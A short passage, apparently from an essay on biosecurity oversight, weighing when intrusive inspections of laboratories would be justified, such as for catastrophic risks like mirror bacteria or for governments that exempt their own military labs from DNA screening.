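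The comparison changes if a single success could end civilisation, as it might with mirror bacteria. A 12% chance would then be intolerable, and people might reasonably accept much more intrusive inspections of the few laboratories able to do such work. It also changes if the plotter is a government. A state can make its own DNA and exempt its military laboratories from its own rules, so domestic screening would not stop it. A night watchman could stop it only with the authority to enter those laboratories, which few governments would grant.
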